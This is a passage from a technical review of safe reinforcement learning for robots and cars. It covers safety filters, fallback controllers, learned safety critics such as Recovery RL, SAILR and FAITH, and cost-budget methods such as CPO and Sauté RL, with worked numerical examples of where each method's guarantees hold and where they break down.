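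For the car at 60 m, the method might sample accelerations of 3.1, 1.2, −0.8 and −3.5 m/s². The agent proposes 2, so the safeguard tries the samples closest to 2 first. 1.2 and 3.1 both fail, and then −0.8 passes. Projection would have found 0, so the random search leaves the car slightly slower. If all four samples had been positive, none would have passed and the car would have braked fully, which is safe but poor for the agent's reward.

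More samples would improve the robot's performance but add nothing to its safety, which depends only on the check and the braking manoeuvre.

The racing planner in *Trajectory Planning Using Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Overtaking Maneuvers in Autonomous Racing* (2024) lacks this structure. Its safety layer replaces an infeasible trajectory with the most similar feasible one from a generated set, measured by the squared distance between the two over time. The search is much like that of Shao and colleagues, but the paper makes the more modest claim that the layer increases robustness and the success rate. A guarantee would also need a verified plan in reserve, because the generated set may contain no feasible trajectory.

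*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes a planner that keeps a safe fallback plan for a car whose view is partly blocked. At each step, the planner samples "hopeful" plans and follows one only if a safe fallback will still be available at the next step. Otherwise, it follows the fallback it found one step earlier. The paper assumes that the car starts with a safe plan and that the calculation includes every state other road users could reach.

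A real robot does not follow its plan exactly, so the check used by Shao and colleagues widens the planned path by a bound on the tracking error. Their safety guarantee depends on this bound being correct, but they estimate it by sampling. If the samples miss the worst error, the check may accept a plan that ends in a collision. They also tested the method only in simulation and with stationary obstacles.

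### When the brakes are weaker than the model

Suppose the car's brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of the 5 m/s² in its model. When the car is 60 m from the wall, the repair step replaces the proposed acceleration with coasting, and one second later the car is 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s. This state passes the safety check, but with the weaker brakes the car needs 50 m to stop. It brakes fully from that moment and still hits the wall at about 9 m/s.

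Replacing the agent's action with braking would have left more room. After one second of braking at 4 m/s², the car would be 42 m away and moving at 16 m/s, a speed from which it needs 32 m to stop. But the check would still assume stronger brakes than the car has, so it could let the agent use up the extra distance in the following seconds.

With a robust margin that allows for brakes as weak as 4 m/s², the car at 20 m/s may coast for another second only if it is at least 70 m from the wall, up from 60 m. At 60 m, it must brake at about 1.9 m/s² or more.

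Over a long plan, small errors can accumulate. If every step could add 10 cm of error and nothing corrected it, a plan of 20 steps would need a margin of 2 m at the end. Feedback reduces this because the controller steers back towards the plan after each disturbance. Wabersich and Zeilinger use this property to tighten the limits gradually along the plan. After i steps, the limits shrink by a fraction

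εᵢ = ε(1 − √ρⁱ)/(1 − √ρ),

where ε sets the size of the tightening and ρ, which is less than 1, describes how quickly feedback can remove a deviation. In the pendulum test, ε was 0.02 and ρ was 0.99. At the end of a 20-step plan, the limits are therefore about 38 per cent tighter, and the angles in the terminal set shrink from 30 degrees either side of hanging to about 19.

With these margins, Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the system stays safe at all times with a chosen probability. The proof requires a region that contains the model's error at every step with that probability, and the error must be small enough for the margin. The proof shows that a small enough error bound exists for any margin but does not give its value. They suggest finding it by running many simulations and reducing the permitted error until no simulation violates the tightened constraints. This is a sensible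 way to tune a filter, but it does not prove that the bound chosen for a particular machine is small enough for the theorem to apply.

*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) extends shielding to random disturbances with a known distribution. The backup controller keeps the machine within a tube around its planned path. The method estimates the size of the tube from sampled trajectories and uses statistical learning theory to obtain a high-probability guarantee. The guarantee accounts for the finite number of samples, but it requires the disturbances to follow the distribution that the designer assumed.

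An engineer can test whether a model is conformant by comparing it with recordings of the real machine. For each recorded step, the engineer enters the state and action into the model and checks whether the recorded next state lies within the predicted range. If any state falls outside its range, the model is not conformant and the engineer has to widen the range. Passing the test doesn't prove that the model is conformant, because the machine could still reach a state outside the predicted range on a later step.

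Suppose the weakest of 99 recorded emergency stops had a deceleration of 4.6 m/s². If the next stop happens under the same conditions, there is a 1 per cent chance that it will be weaker than all of them. That chance is too high for a fleet that makes thousands of emergency stops to treat 4.6 m/s² as a lower limit. If every recorded stop was on a dry road, the 1 per cent figure does not apply to wet roads.

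Wider margins also make a machine less useful. A gripper 8 cm wide fits into a 10 cm gap, but not if the check adds 2 cm on each side. *X-Safe* (2026), which proposes a safeguard for robot arms, argues that methods combining simplified robot models with reachability analysis have this problem, and that their caution makes close work such as grasping an object among clutter difficult.

A filter also needs a way to respond when the machine has already left the states for which a safe plan exists. In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), Wabersich and Zeilinger note that minor deviations from the model can make a predictive safety filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem with soft constraints, which always has a solution and over time brings the machine back to states where the original filter works. This recovery cannot undo damage that occurs before the machine returns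 to those states, and it could not improve on what the car at 40 m with weak brakes is already doing.

### Collisions that other people cause

Some obstacles, such as people and vehicles, move. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) addresses this for a robot arm that shares its workspace with a person. The agent sets intermediate goals for the arm's joints, and a shield that runs more often plans how to reach them. Each new plan needs a failsafe trajectory that follows the same path and brings the arm to a complete stop. The shield checks the arm's trajectory against every region the person could reach. If it cannot verify the new plan, the arm follows the last failsafe trajectory that passed.

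Even a perfect check of this kind cannot stop the person from walking into the stationary arm. The usual solution is passive safety, which requires only that the machine is at rest if a collision happens. This guarantee is useful for a slow robot arm in a factory but offers less protection on a motorway, where a stationary car can cause a serious accident.

Under legal safety, the check instead covers only what other road users could do while obeying the traffic rules. An oncoming car could physically swerve into the opposite lane at any moment, but a check that allowed for this would reject almost every action on an ordinary two-way road, including staying parked beside it. The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* therefore calculates only where other road users could legally go. Its guarantee covers a driver who pulls out legally from behind a parked van, but not one who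 runs a red light.

The weaker specifications that Krasowski and colleagues describe are reasonable, since no controller can prevent every collision that other people might cause. But they make the guarantee partly about who is at fault, so a car can satisfy legal safety on every trip and still have more collisions than a cautious human driver, who expects some people to break the rules.

### When stopping is itself unsafe

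Most of the backup controllers described so far bring the machine to rest, which works only if stopping is safe. Suppose a lorry is following the braking car, also at 20 m/s, and its driver takes a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s². The car stops in 40 m but the lorry needs 70 m, so the lorry will hit the car if it starts less than 30 m behind. A check that ignores the lorry may accept a path on which the car avoids the wall but is hit from behind. Under legal safety, the designer might treat keeping enough distance as the lorry driver's responsibility, but the stronger specification requires the check to simulate the lorry too.

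Some machines can rest safely only for a limited time. Bastani gives a hovering quadcopter as an example of a safe resting point, but a real quadcopter eventually runs out of power. Its state would have to include its battery charge, and the invariant safe set could contain only states with enough charge to reach a landing site. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup controller has to fly a holding pattern or land.

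A resting point can also be unstable. A motionless, perfectly upright pole stays up in theory, but the slightest push topples it. Bastani's solution is to surround each such point with a region in which a feedback controller provably keeps the pole up. He uses a function V(x) that measures how far the state x is from rest, and looks for a value ε such that

V(next state) ≤ V(x) whenever V(x) ≤ ε.

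If V starts at or below ε, it then stays there, so the region is invariant. The controller and V come from a linear approximation of the dynamics, and a computer searches for the largest ε for which this condition holds and every state in the region is safe. To keep the search manageable, the computer requires certain polynomials to be sums of squares, which is stricter than requiring them never to be negative. The region can therefore be smaller than necessary, but it never includes an unsafe state.

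The proof applies only if the dynamics are polynomials. The cart-pole dynamics contain sines and cosines, so Bastani replaced them with a degree-five polynomial approximation. He acknowledges that the guarantee does not hold for such approximations, though he expects them to be accurate enough in practice. The perfect safety record in his cart-pole test is therefore an experimental result, supported by a proof about a slightly different system.

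### A fallback that only has to reach the goal

When a fallback policy is combined with a trained one, a proof about the fallback carries over to the combined system only for the property it establishes, which may not be safety. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, assume a fallback policy that provably brings the system to a goal set and keeps it there, though perhaps inefficiently, as with a stable robot-arm controller that wastes energy. Their CALF-Wrapper combines this policy with a trained one that usually earns more reward but has no such proof.

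At each step, the wrapper chooses between the two policies using the trained policy's critic, a network that estimates future reward. This takes one critic evaluation, one random number and a few comparisons. It needs no system model or optimisation, so it requires much less computation than a predictive safety filter. Malaniya and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the combined system inherits the fallback policy's goal-reaching property. They also give probability bounds on how long the system takes to settle and how far it strays from the goal set during a given period.

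The paper on the wrapper states that it does not detect or prevent constraint violations. A delivery robot, for example, might have a fallback policy that always brings it to its dock, whatever the trained policy did before. That guarantee does not stop the trained policy from first driving across a flower bed, or the fallback policy from crossing it again on the way back. To prevent both, the designer would need a fallback policy that provably avoids the flower bed and a check that hands over control while the robot can still avoid it.

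In tests on four simulated control tasks, Malaniya and colleagues report that the wrapper could perform effectively while achieving the highest possible observed rate of reaching the goal. That rate measures how often the system reaches the goal and stays there, so a robot could achieve it even if it crossed a forbidden area on every trip.

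## Learned safety critics and recovery policies

A repair step usually needs a model of the machine to hand over control in time. If no good model exists, for example because a robot steers by camera images, a designer can train the safety check and the fallback on experience. The check is then a safety critic, a learned function that estimates the future danger after an action. The linear safety layer of Dalal and colleagues predicts only the next step, whereas a safety critic is meant to account for all later steps too. In principle, it could reject coasting towards a wall while the car still has room to stop.

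### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train a task policy that pursues the reward, a safety critic, and a recovery policy that tries to bring the agent back to safety. Let C(s) be 1 if state s violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. The critic estimates

Q_risk(s, a) = E[Σ γ_riskᵗ C(s_t)],

where the agent takes action a in state s and then continues with its usual mix of task and recovery actions.

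Every episode ends at the first violation, so C equals 1 at most once per episode. If the discount factor γ_risk is 1, the sum is 1 in an episode with a violation and 0 in any other, so its average is the probability of a violation. For instance, if 7 in 100 episodes from some state end in a crash, the risk from that state is 0.07.

Thananjeyan and colleagues used values of γ_risk between 0.5 and 0.85. When they raised it too far, the estimated risk spread so widely that it became hard to tell safe states from unsafe ones. But a low value gives little weight to crashes more than a few steps away. In their maze task, γ_risk was 0.5 and the highest permitted risk, ε_risk, was 0.15. A crash that is certain to happen in three steps counts as only 0.5³ = 0.125, which is within the limit even if the critic is perfectly trained.

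At each step, the task policy proposes an action. The agent executes it if its estimated risk is at most ε_risk, and otherwise executes an action from the recovery policy. The recovery policy is either trained to minimise the estimated risk directly or minimises it by planning with a learned model of the robot's movements. The agent does not check whether the recovery action meets the threshold.

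Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot that had to move its tool to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. To show the critic what violations look like, they first collected data by steering the agents into obstacles or, in the block-lifting tasks, by adding noise to the gripper's movements near the blocks. The table shows how much data they used and, in the last column, the share of later violations that happened while the recovery policy was in control. The share is given as a range where they tested both kinds of recovery policy. The table omits two simple navigation tasks in which violations were very rare.

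| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with violations | Later violations during recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83–86% |
| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 58–72% |
| Lifting a block without toppling others | 20,000 | 363 | 95–98% |
| The same with a moving arm in the way | 20,000 | 896 | 27–55% |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% |

In the block-lifting task, the critic nearly always flagged danger before a violation, but either the recovery policy's action was poor or the flag came too late for any action to help. On the surgical robot, the critic had accepted the action every time a violation happened, so the agent did not switch to the recovery policy, and a better one would not have prevented those violations.

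The paper's main measure is the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of violations plus one. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation and 3 times higher on the robot. The ratio is reasonable for comparing learning algorithms, but on its own it is a weak measure of safety. An agent with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 10, the same as an agent with 9 successes and no violations. In the plots of total violations, Recovery RL is among the safest methods on every simulated task, though it still violates constraints on most of them. Thananjeyan and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work.

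### SAILR and the extra risk of an action

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, do prove a bound. Their method, SAILR, asks how much riskier the proposed action is than handing control to a backup policy μ now. It intervenes if this difference, called the advantage, exceeds a threshold η:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η.

Suppose the proposed action carries a 20 per cent risk and the backup policy a 1 per cent risk. Recovery RL with a threshold of 30 per cent would accept the action, but SAILR with η at 5 per cent would reject it because it is 19 percentage points riskier than the backup policy. If both options carried a 60 per cent risk, Recovery RL would switch to its recovery policy, while SAILR would leave the agent in control because the backup policy would be no safer.

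The bound follows from adding up these differences. The agent starts with the risk of the backup policy, and each accepted action can add at most η. Wagener and colleagues prove that, whatever policy the agent proposes actions from,

risk of failure ≤ Q(start, μ) + min(σ + η, 2γ)/(1 − γ).

The risk on the left is discounted, so a failure after t steps is weighted by γᵗ. Dividing by 1 − γ sums the discounted contributions of all the steps. If γ is 0.99, the backup policy has a 1 per cent risk from the start, η is 0.05 percentage points and σ is zero, the bound is 1 + 0.05/0.01 = 6 per cent.

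The proof assumes that the agent can never leave an unsafe state once it has entered one. For the bound to be useful, the backup policy must also be safe from the starting states with high probability, though it need not be safe everywhere. The demanding assumption is about the critic. For every safe state and every action, the estimated risk must satisfy

Q(s, a) + σ ≥ c(s, a) + γE[Q(s′, μ)],

where c is the immediate cost of failure and s′ is the next state. This means that the critic may underestimate danger by at most σ relative to its own estimate one step later. An exact critic for the backup policy meets the condition with σ = 0.

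Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a simulated point robot and on a half-cheetah, a running robot that had to keep one body part within a range of heights. On the half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than methods that learn under a cost constraint. One version, which used only the predicted height after the next action, had no violations during training. Wagener and colleagues say that the versions that plan several steps ahead probably meet the critic condition, but they make no such claim for this one, so it has no useful bound on its violations.

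### Reusing past escapes

*Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (Hsu, Huang and Ha, 2021) builds a much cruder recovery policy than this from actions that previously reduced danger. The method gives each state a danger score between 0 (safe) and 1 (failed), based for example on the distance to the nearest obstacle. Whenever an action lowers the score from 0.5 or above to below 0.5, the method stores the action, its reward and some features of the state. It then clusters stored examples with similar features.

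When the agent is next in danger, the method finds the cluster that best matches its state. If the proposed action is stored in that cluster, the agent executes it. Otherwise, it executes the stored action that earned the most reward.

This is a heuristic. The action with the highest reward may not be the safest, and a swerve that avoided an obstacle in one state may hit another obstacle in a slightly different state from the same cluster. The memory also handles long escapes badly. If a robot needs five steps to get out of danger, the method stores only the last step, because only that one takes the score below 0.5.

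Adding the memory to TRPO still reduced total failures during training by 44 to 94 per cent in six simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. But in one navigation task, the failure rate stayed between 43 and 56 per cent however many clusters Hsu and colleagues used.

### Learned filters in 2026

Two designs from autumn 2026 use stronger critics and apply them to walking robots. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, define a harm function h(s) that is negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. For a robot near a person, it could be how far any part of the robot reaches into the person's space. Their critic estimates the worst harm that will ever occur if the robot takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards:

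Q(s, a) = max{h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)}.

An action is acceptable if Q is zero or less. With an exact critic, this test would identify the largest invariant safe set, as reachability-based filters do.

FAITH also learns the search for a substitute. A neural network takes the proposed action and outputs a correction, and training minimises

‖executed − proposed‖² + λ · max(0, Q(s, executed) + δ),

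where δ is a safety margin. The weight λ has to be large. Suppose an action exceeds the limit by 0.5, and each unit of correction lowers Q by 1. With λ = 0.4, the cheapest correction is 0.2, so the executed action still exceeds the limit by 0.3. With λ of 1 or more, the cheapest correction is the full 0.5. If no action is acceptable, a large λ pushes the network towards the action with the least predicted harm.

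During operation, only the task policy and the correction network run. The critic does not check the corrected action, so a mistake by the correction network goes straight to the robot.

Zhang and colleagues first tested FAITH on an object that moves along a line, much like the braking car, and on Car-Circle, a standard simulated driving task. FAITH had no violations when it started from states where safety was possible. The table shows the average percentage of safe episodes over three training runs for the full method and for versions with one change each.

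| Version | Object on a line | Car-Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100 | 100 |
| Numerical search with the same critic | 100 | 96.9 |
| No training data from the backup policy | 83.9 | 97.7 |
| A quarter of the largest λ | 0.01 | 95.3 |

They then simulated a humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to walk without entering a protected area. With the filter, the robot stayed safe in all but two of 4,096 episodes (99.95 per cent), compared with 80.4 per cent without a filter, and kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered reward. Both failures were avoidable, because each episode began with the robot standing still outside the area, where it could have stayed.

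In a harder test that began with a push to the robot, FAITH raised the share of safe episodes from 21.5 to 85.5 per cent, partly by letting the robot fall away from the protected area. A filter based on a simplified model of the robot reached 84.5 per cent. Nobody knows how many of the remaining failures were avoidable, because the true set of safe states is unknown. Zhang and colleagues say that FAITH has no formal safety guarantee, and they reported no safety statistics for their demonstrations on a physical humanoid.

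In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The safety critic and the fallback policy learned by playing against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail.

The filter executes a proposed action if the critic accepts it. Otherwise, it takes a fixed number of gradient steps to search for a nearby action that the critic accepts, and uses the learned fallback if it finds none. Certified filters also fall back on a backup controller, but here neither the check nor the fallback has a safety proof.

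Wu and colleagues compared their method, S2C, with four algorithms that teach safety through training. They also added the S2C filter to each of the four after training. The table shows the percentage of simulated games without a safety violation. In the symmetric game, both robots try to score, while in the asymmetric game, one attacks and the other defends.

| Training method | Symmetric, no filter | Symmetric, with filter | Asymmetric, no filter | Asymmetric, with filter |
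|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the episode on a violation | 84.2 | 87.6 | 69.7 | 69.1 |
| Penalise violations | 75.9 | 89.2 | 68.9 | 76.6 |
| CPO (limits expected violations) | 65.3 | 84.3 | 46.9 | 71.4 |
| PPO with an adaptive penalty | 69.1 | 91.5 | 67.6 | 75.7 |
| S2C | – | 90.0 | – | 87.9 |

The filter usually helped, but in the asymmetric game the safe rate with a filter still ranged from 69 to 88 per cent across policies. A filter that met all four conditions for all-time safety would have prevented violations under every policy. S2C had an advantage because its policies had adapted to the filter during training. The paper's theorem assumes a perfect filter, which the learned one only approximates.

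### Why a better search cannot fix the critic

A learned critic is a heuristic check that can wrongly accept an unsafe action, and one such error can lead to a crash. A perfect search for the accepted action closest to the agent's proposal does not prevent this, because that action may be the one wrongly accepted.

Trying more actions can make a repair step less safe. If only the fallback action is safe in some state, and the critic wrongly accepts one in a thousand of the others, a single random proposal will almost certainly be rejected and the fallback used instead. But a repair step that tries 1,025 random actions before using the fallback has about a 64 per cent chance of finding one that the critic wrongly accepts, assuming the errors are independent. This may be why numerical search, which used 1,025 samples, was slightly less safe than FAITH's correction network in Car-Circle, though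 Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

SAILR's bound shows how accurate a critic would need to be. If the critic's estimates are wrong by up to e, σ can grow by (1 + γ)e. With γ = 0.99 and an error of one percentage point, σ can grow by 0.0199 and the bound by 199 percentage points, which puts the bound above 100 per cent, where it rules out nothing. To add no more than 5 percentage points to the bound, the error would have to stay below about 0.025 percentage points for every safe state and every action.

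Critics are probably least accurate in dangerous states that the agent rarely visits, because most of their training data come from safe states, as with a linear safety layer trained on operating logs. In the block-lifting task without the moving arm, only 363 of the 20,000 recorded steps contained a violation, so a classifier that labelled every step safe would have been right 98 per cent of the time. A filter that keeps the agent out of danger makes the problem worse, because it produces few new examples of dangerous states.

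A critic's errors can spread because it learns the risk of an action partly from its own estimate for the next state. If it underestimates the danger at the edge of a cliff, it will also underestimate the danger of walking towards the edge.

The choice of training data therefore matters. Recovery RL performed much worse when Thananjeyan and colleagues removed the initial training on recorded violations. FAITH keeps old unsafe examples and sometimes runs its backup policy to give the critic data from states that the task policy might not reach. Removing the backup policy's data reduced safety in both tasks in the table. Thananjeyan and colleagues also trained two critics and used the higher risk estimate, which makes the check more cautious. But if a dangerous state is missing from both critics' training data, both may classify it as safe.

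### What a perfect test record supports

Testing can limit the plausible failure rate of a learned filter even without a proof. If each episode independently fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent for 1,000 episodes gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3 per cent.

If a policy completes 1,000 test episodes without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3 per cent per episode, or roughly 3/n for any large number of episodes n. If the true rate were higher, the test would produce at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. A fleet that runs 1,000 episodes a day could still have about three failures a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million episodes without a failure.

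The same reasoning works when there are some failures. Two failures in 4,096 episodes, as for the walking humanoid, give an upper bound of about 0.15 per cent on the failure rate. Small tests give much looser bounds. S2C stayed safe in eight of ten attacking trials against a human on a real field, which is compatible with a true safe rate from about 44 to 97 per cent.

These bounds hold only if the designer chooses the controller before the test. If someone tests 20 controllers and reports only the best, a perfect record may be partly luck. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by using separate episodes to choose among saved versions of each controller.

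A safety record also applies only to the trained controller that was tested. When FAITH trained without data from its backup policy, the average safety rate for the object on a line was 83.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 27.9 points. With three training runs, those figures imply that two controllers were almost perfectly safe and the third was safe only about 52 per cent of the time. Thousands of successful episodes with one of the safer controllers would not have revealed the problem with the third. For the same reason, if a controller keeps learning after its test, as Recovery RL can, the test record gradually ceases to apply to it.

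Finally, the bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. In Wu and colleagues' trials against a human, the CPO robot defended ten times without a violation, mainly because it moved passively across the field and did not contest the attacker. Those ten trials give an upper bound of about 26 per cent on the violation rate, but when the CPO robot attacked, it violated a safety constraint in all ten trials.

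## Cost budgets over a whole episode

Filters for cars and robots check whether the machine can still avoid unsafe states after an action. Most algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning instead limit the total cost of an episode, and a repair step that checks each action separately cannot enforce that limit. Suppose the budget is 1 and each of an episode's ten steps costs 0.2. A repair step that rejects only actions costing more than 0.5 would never intervene, and the episode would cost 2.

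Lowering the limit to 0.1 per step would enforce the budget, since the total cost over ten steps could then be at most 1. But it would block an agent that incurs a cost of 0.5 on each of two valuable steps and nothing on the other eight, which is within the budget. The lower limit also works only if the designer knows the length of the episode, because over 20 steps it would allow a total of 2.

### Keeping enough in reserve for the fallback

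A better repair step keeps a running total and accepts an action only if a fallback policy could finish the episode with what would be left:

cost so far + cost of this action + cost of the fallback afterwards ≤ budget.

Suppose the fallback costs 0.05 per step. The first normal action costs 0.2 and nine fallback steps would add 0.45, for a projected total of 0.65, so the repair step accepts the action. The second action raises the projected total to 0.80 and the third to 0.95. A fourth would raise it to 1.10, so the fallback takes over for the last seven steps and the episode costs 0.95.

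If the fallback has a cost of 0.15 per step, ten steps cost 1.5, and the budget is already impossible to meet when the episode starts. This is the same failure as the car that starts 30 m from the wall and needs 40 m to stop.

The induction argument for all-time safety also applies to cost budgets. Every accepted action leaves enough budget for the fallback, and each fallback step uses only what the repair step had reserved for it. The episode therefore stays within budget if the fallback could run for the whole episode without exceeding it and the cost predictions are correct. These predictions must depend on the state. A robot farther from its charger needs more energy to return, so the check must use the fallback's cost from the state the proposed action leads to.

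The rule does not help the agent decide when to use its budget. It would allow three normal steps anywhere in the episode, but an agent that always proposes the normal action uses them up at the beginning, even if the last three steps give ten times as much reward.

### When the fallback's cost is uncertain

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, apply this rule to systems whose dynamics the agent has to learn. Their algorithm, SOOPER, executes the proposed action if

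cost so far + γᵗ Q(s_t, a_t) < d,

where d is the budget, and otherwise executes an action from a cautious policy that the designer supplies. Q estimates the discounted cost of taking the action and following the cautious policy afterwards. To guard against errors in the learned model, SOOPER adds a penalty to the cost of each predicted step, in proportion to the model's uncertainty there. The weight on this penalty includes the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ is 0.99, so a little uncertainty can use up a lot of budget.

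Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The proof assumes Gaussian noise, known limits on how sharply the dynamics and costs can change, and an uncertainty range that contains the true dynamics. The cautious policy must also meet the budget under every model consistent with the agent's initial knowledge.

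The guarantee applies to expected cost because Q is an average. Suppose an episode has cost 0.6 so far, and the fallback will add either 0 or 0.7 with equal chance. The expected total is 0.95, which is within the budget, but half of these episodes end at 1.3 and exceed it. To keep every episode within budget, the check would have to use the fallback's highest possible cost, 0.7.

A check that adds the cost so far to the expected future cost can even let the average cost exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is 1, and the first action costs nothing and leads with equal chance to a lucky state, where the fallback costs nothing, or an unlucky one, where it costs 1.8. The expected cost is 0.9, so the check accepts the action. In the lucky state, the cost so far is zero, so the check also accepts an action that costs 0.95. In the unlucky state, the fallback runs and costs 1.8. The average cost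 is then 1.375. The theorem's assumptions do not seem to exclude this case, so the guarantee looks most reliable where noise has little effect on the fallback's cost.

Limiting the sum used in SAILR's bound would avoid the problem. That sum is the fallback's expected cost at the start plus the extra expected cost of each accepted action. In the example, the first action uses 0.9 of the budget whichever state follows, so the agent can add only 0.1 in the lucky state.

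Discounting also loosens the budget. With γ at 0.99, an agent that incurs a cost of 0.01 at every step never exceeds a discounted total of 1, but its undiscounted total reaches 10 after 1,000 steps.

### Showing the agent what is left

An agent can plan its spending only if it knows how much remains. At the eighth step of the example, whether it can afford another 0.2 depends on earlier steps that the ordinary state does not record. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d and changes after each step to

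z′ = (z − l)/γ_l,

where l is the cost of the step and γ_l the discount factor for costs. In their experiments γ_l is 1, so this is plain subtraction. Once z falls below zero, every further step brings a fixed penalty n in place of its usual score. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train in the modified environment.

With an infinite penalty, any chance of exceeding the budget would make the expected penalty infinite, so an optimal policy with a finite expected score must stay within the budget with probability one. Real training uses a finite penalty and produces a policy that is only approximately optimal, so the theorem does not cover the trained network. Sauté RL also never overrides an action, and Sootla and colleagues say it does not address violations during training.

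The Sauté RL paper tested each method on 100 episodes for each of five training runs. On a pendulum task with a budget of 30, the algorithms PPO, TRPO and SAC all stayed within the budget in every test episode when combined with Sauté RL. For each algorithm, 500 episodes without an overrun show only that the average overrun rate is probably below 0.6 per cent. On a harder task, where a simulated robot had to navigate around an unsafe region, a few episodes exceeded the budget.

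On a double pendulum, raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of overruns, but some returned at values of 10,000 and above, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. Removing z from the state had a larger effect than changing n. Without z, the policy had no information about its remaining budget, so it left much of the budget unused and did the task worse.

### Repairing the policy update

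A repair can also act on the policy itself. After each batch of episodes, a learning algorithm proposes a change to the policy, and the repair alters this change to keep the next policy's expected cost within the budget. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method of this kind, usually called CPO.

The agent has data only from its current policy. CPO estimates the cost of a new policy from how much more its actions would cost in the states that the current policy visits. If the new policy visits different states, the estimate can be badly wrong. CPO therefore restricts the new policy to a trust region, the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ.

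CPO treats reward and cost as linear in the policy's parameters to make the calculation manageable. Suppose there are two parameters and the trust region is a circle of radius 0.2 around their current values. Raising either parameter by 1 would raise the reward by 1, and raising the first would also raise the cost by 1. Without a budget, the best update raises both by 0.14. If the policy's cost is only 0.1 below the budget, that update would exceed the budget by 0.04, so CPO raises the first parameter by 0.10 and the second by 0.17.

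If the policy is already 0.3 over the budget, no update in the circle can bring it within budget, because the largest available cut is 0.2. CPO then makes a recovery update, which ignores the reward and goes as far as the trust region allows in the direction that reduces cost fastest. Here, that means lowering the first parameter by 0.2. The predicted excess falls to 0.1, and the next ordinary update can remove the rest. Until then, the agent acts under a policy that is over the budget. Achiam and colleagues used this recovery with one constraint, but with several constraints, reducing one cost could raise another.

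*SB-TRPO* (2025) has no separate recovery phase. Each update aims to reduce the cost by at least a chosen fraction of the largest reduction available, and to improve the reward within that constraint. With a fraction of one half, an update in the example could lower the first parameter by 0.10 and still raise the second by 0.17.

### Why CPO still overspends

Achiam and colleagues prove that if the current policy and CPO's exact update are related as described, the new policy's cost is at most

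d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost in any state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows the cost to exceed the budget by up to 140. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing at these values. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would keep every policy within the budget, but they note that its steps might be very small and propose CPO as a practical approximation.

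The implemented version adds further errors because its linear approximation ignores curvature and it has to estimate costs from a limited number of episodes. If the cost per episode has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.05. A policy with a true average cost of 1.05 then appears to meet a budget of 1 in about one in six such batches.

In the original experiments with simulated robots, CPO kept the average cost close to the limit on every task, and almost exactly at the limit on the two simplest. The plots show averages over training runs, so they do not show how many episodes went over the limit. To leave a margin, Achiam and colleagues increased the cost by a learned estimate of the chance that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state. This almost completely made up for the approximation errors.

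Later tests measured safety in individual episodes. On Sootla and colleagues' double pendulum, where only the starting position is random, CPO learned to favour the task from some positions and safety from others. Its average cost met the budget, but costs varied widely between episodes, and some episodes resembled those of an agent with no constraint. CPO also committed frequent violations in Wu and colleagues' robot games, but this is weaker evidence against it because a game counted as unsafe after a single violation, a stricter test than CPO was designed for.

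Researchers are still working on how to deal with infeasible policies that result from poor starting points and approximation errors. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines a trust region with penalties to address them.

### Updates that allow for curvature

A designer who knows how sharply the cost can curve can correct the linear estimate. Suppose a policy is 0.3 below its budget and its cost initially rises at a rate of 1 as a parameter increases. The linear estimate allows an increase of 0.3. But if the slope can change by up to 2 per unit, an increase of x could raise the cost by x + x², so an increase of 0.3 could put the policy 0.09 over budget. The largest increase guaranteed to stay within budget is about 0.24.

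Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build such an allowance into each update. They prove that a policy within the budget leads to another one within the budget with probability at least 1 − 2δ, provided the algorithm estimates costs from enough episodes. One of their requirements is

N > 2σ² log(1/δ)/M²,

where σ is the largest possible cost of an episode and M depends mainly on how far the policy is below its budget. For a ten-step task with costs of up to 1 per step and little discounting, σ is about 10. If M is 0.1 and δ is 0.01, one update needs about 92,000 episodes. Halving M quadruples that number, so the guarantee becomes very expensive close to the limit, where good policies often lie. A second requirement, for estimating the slope of the cost, also grows with the number of parameters.

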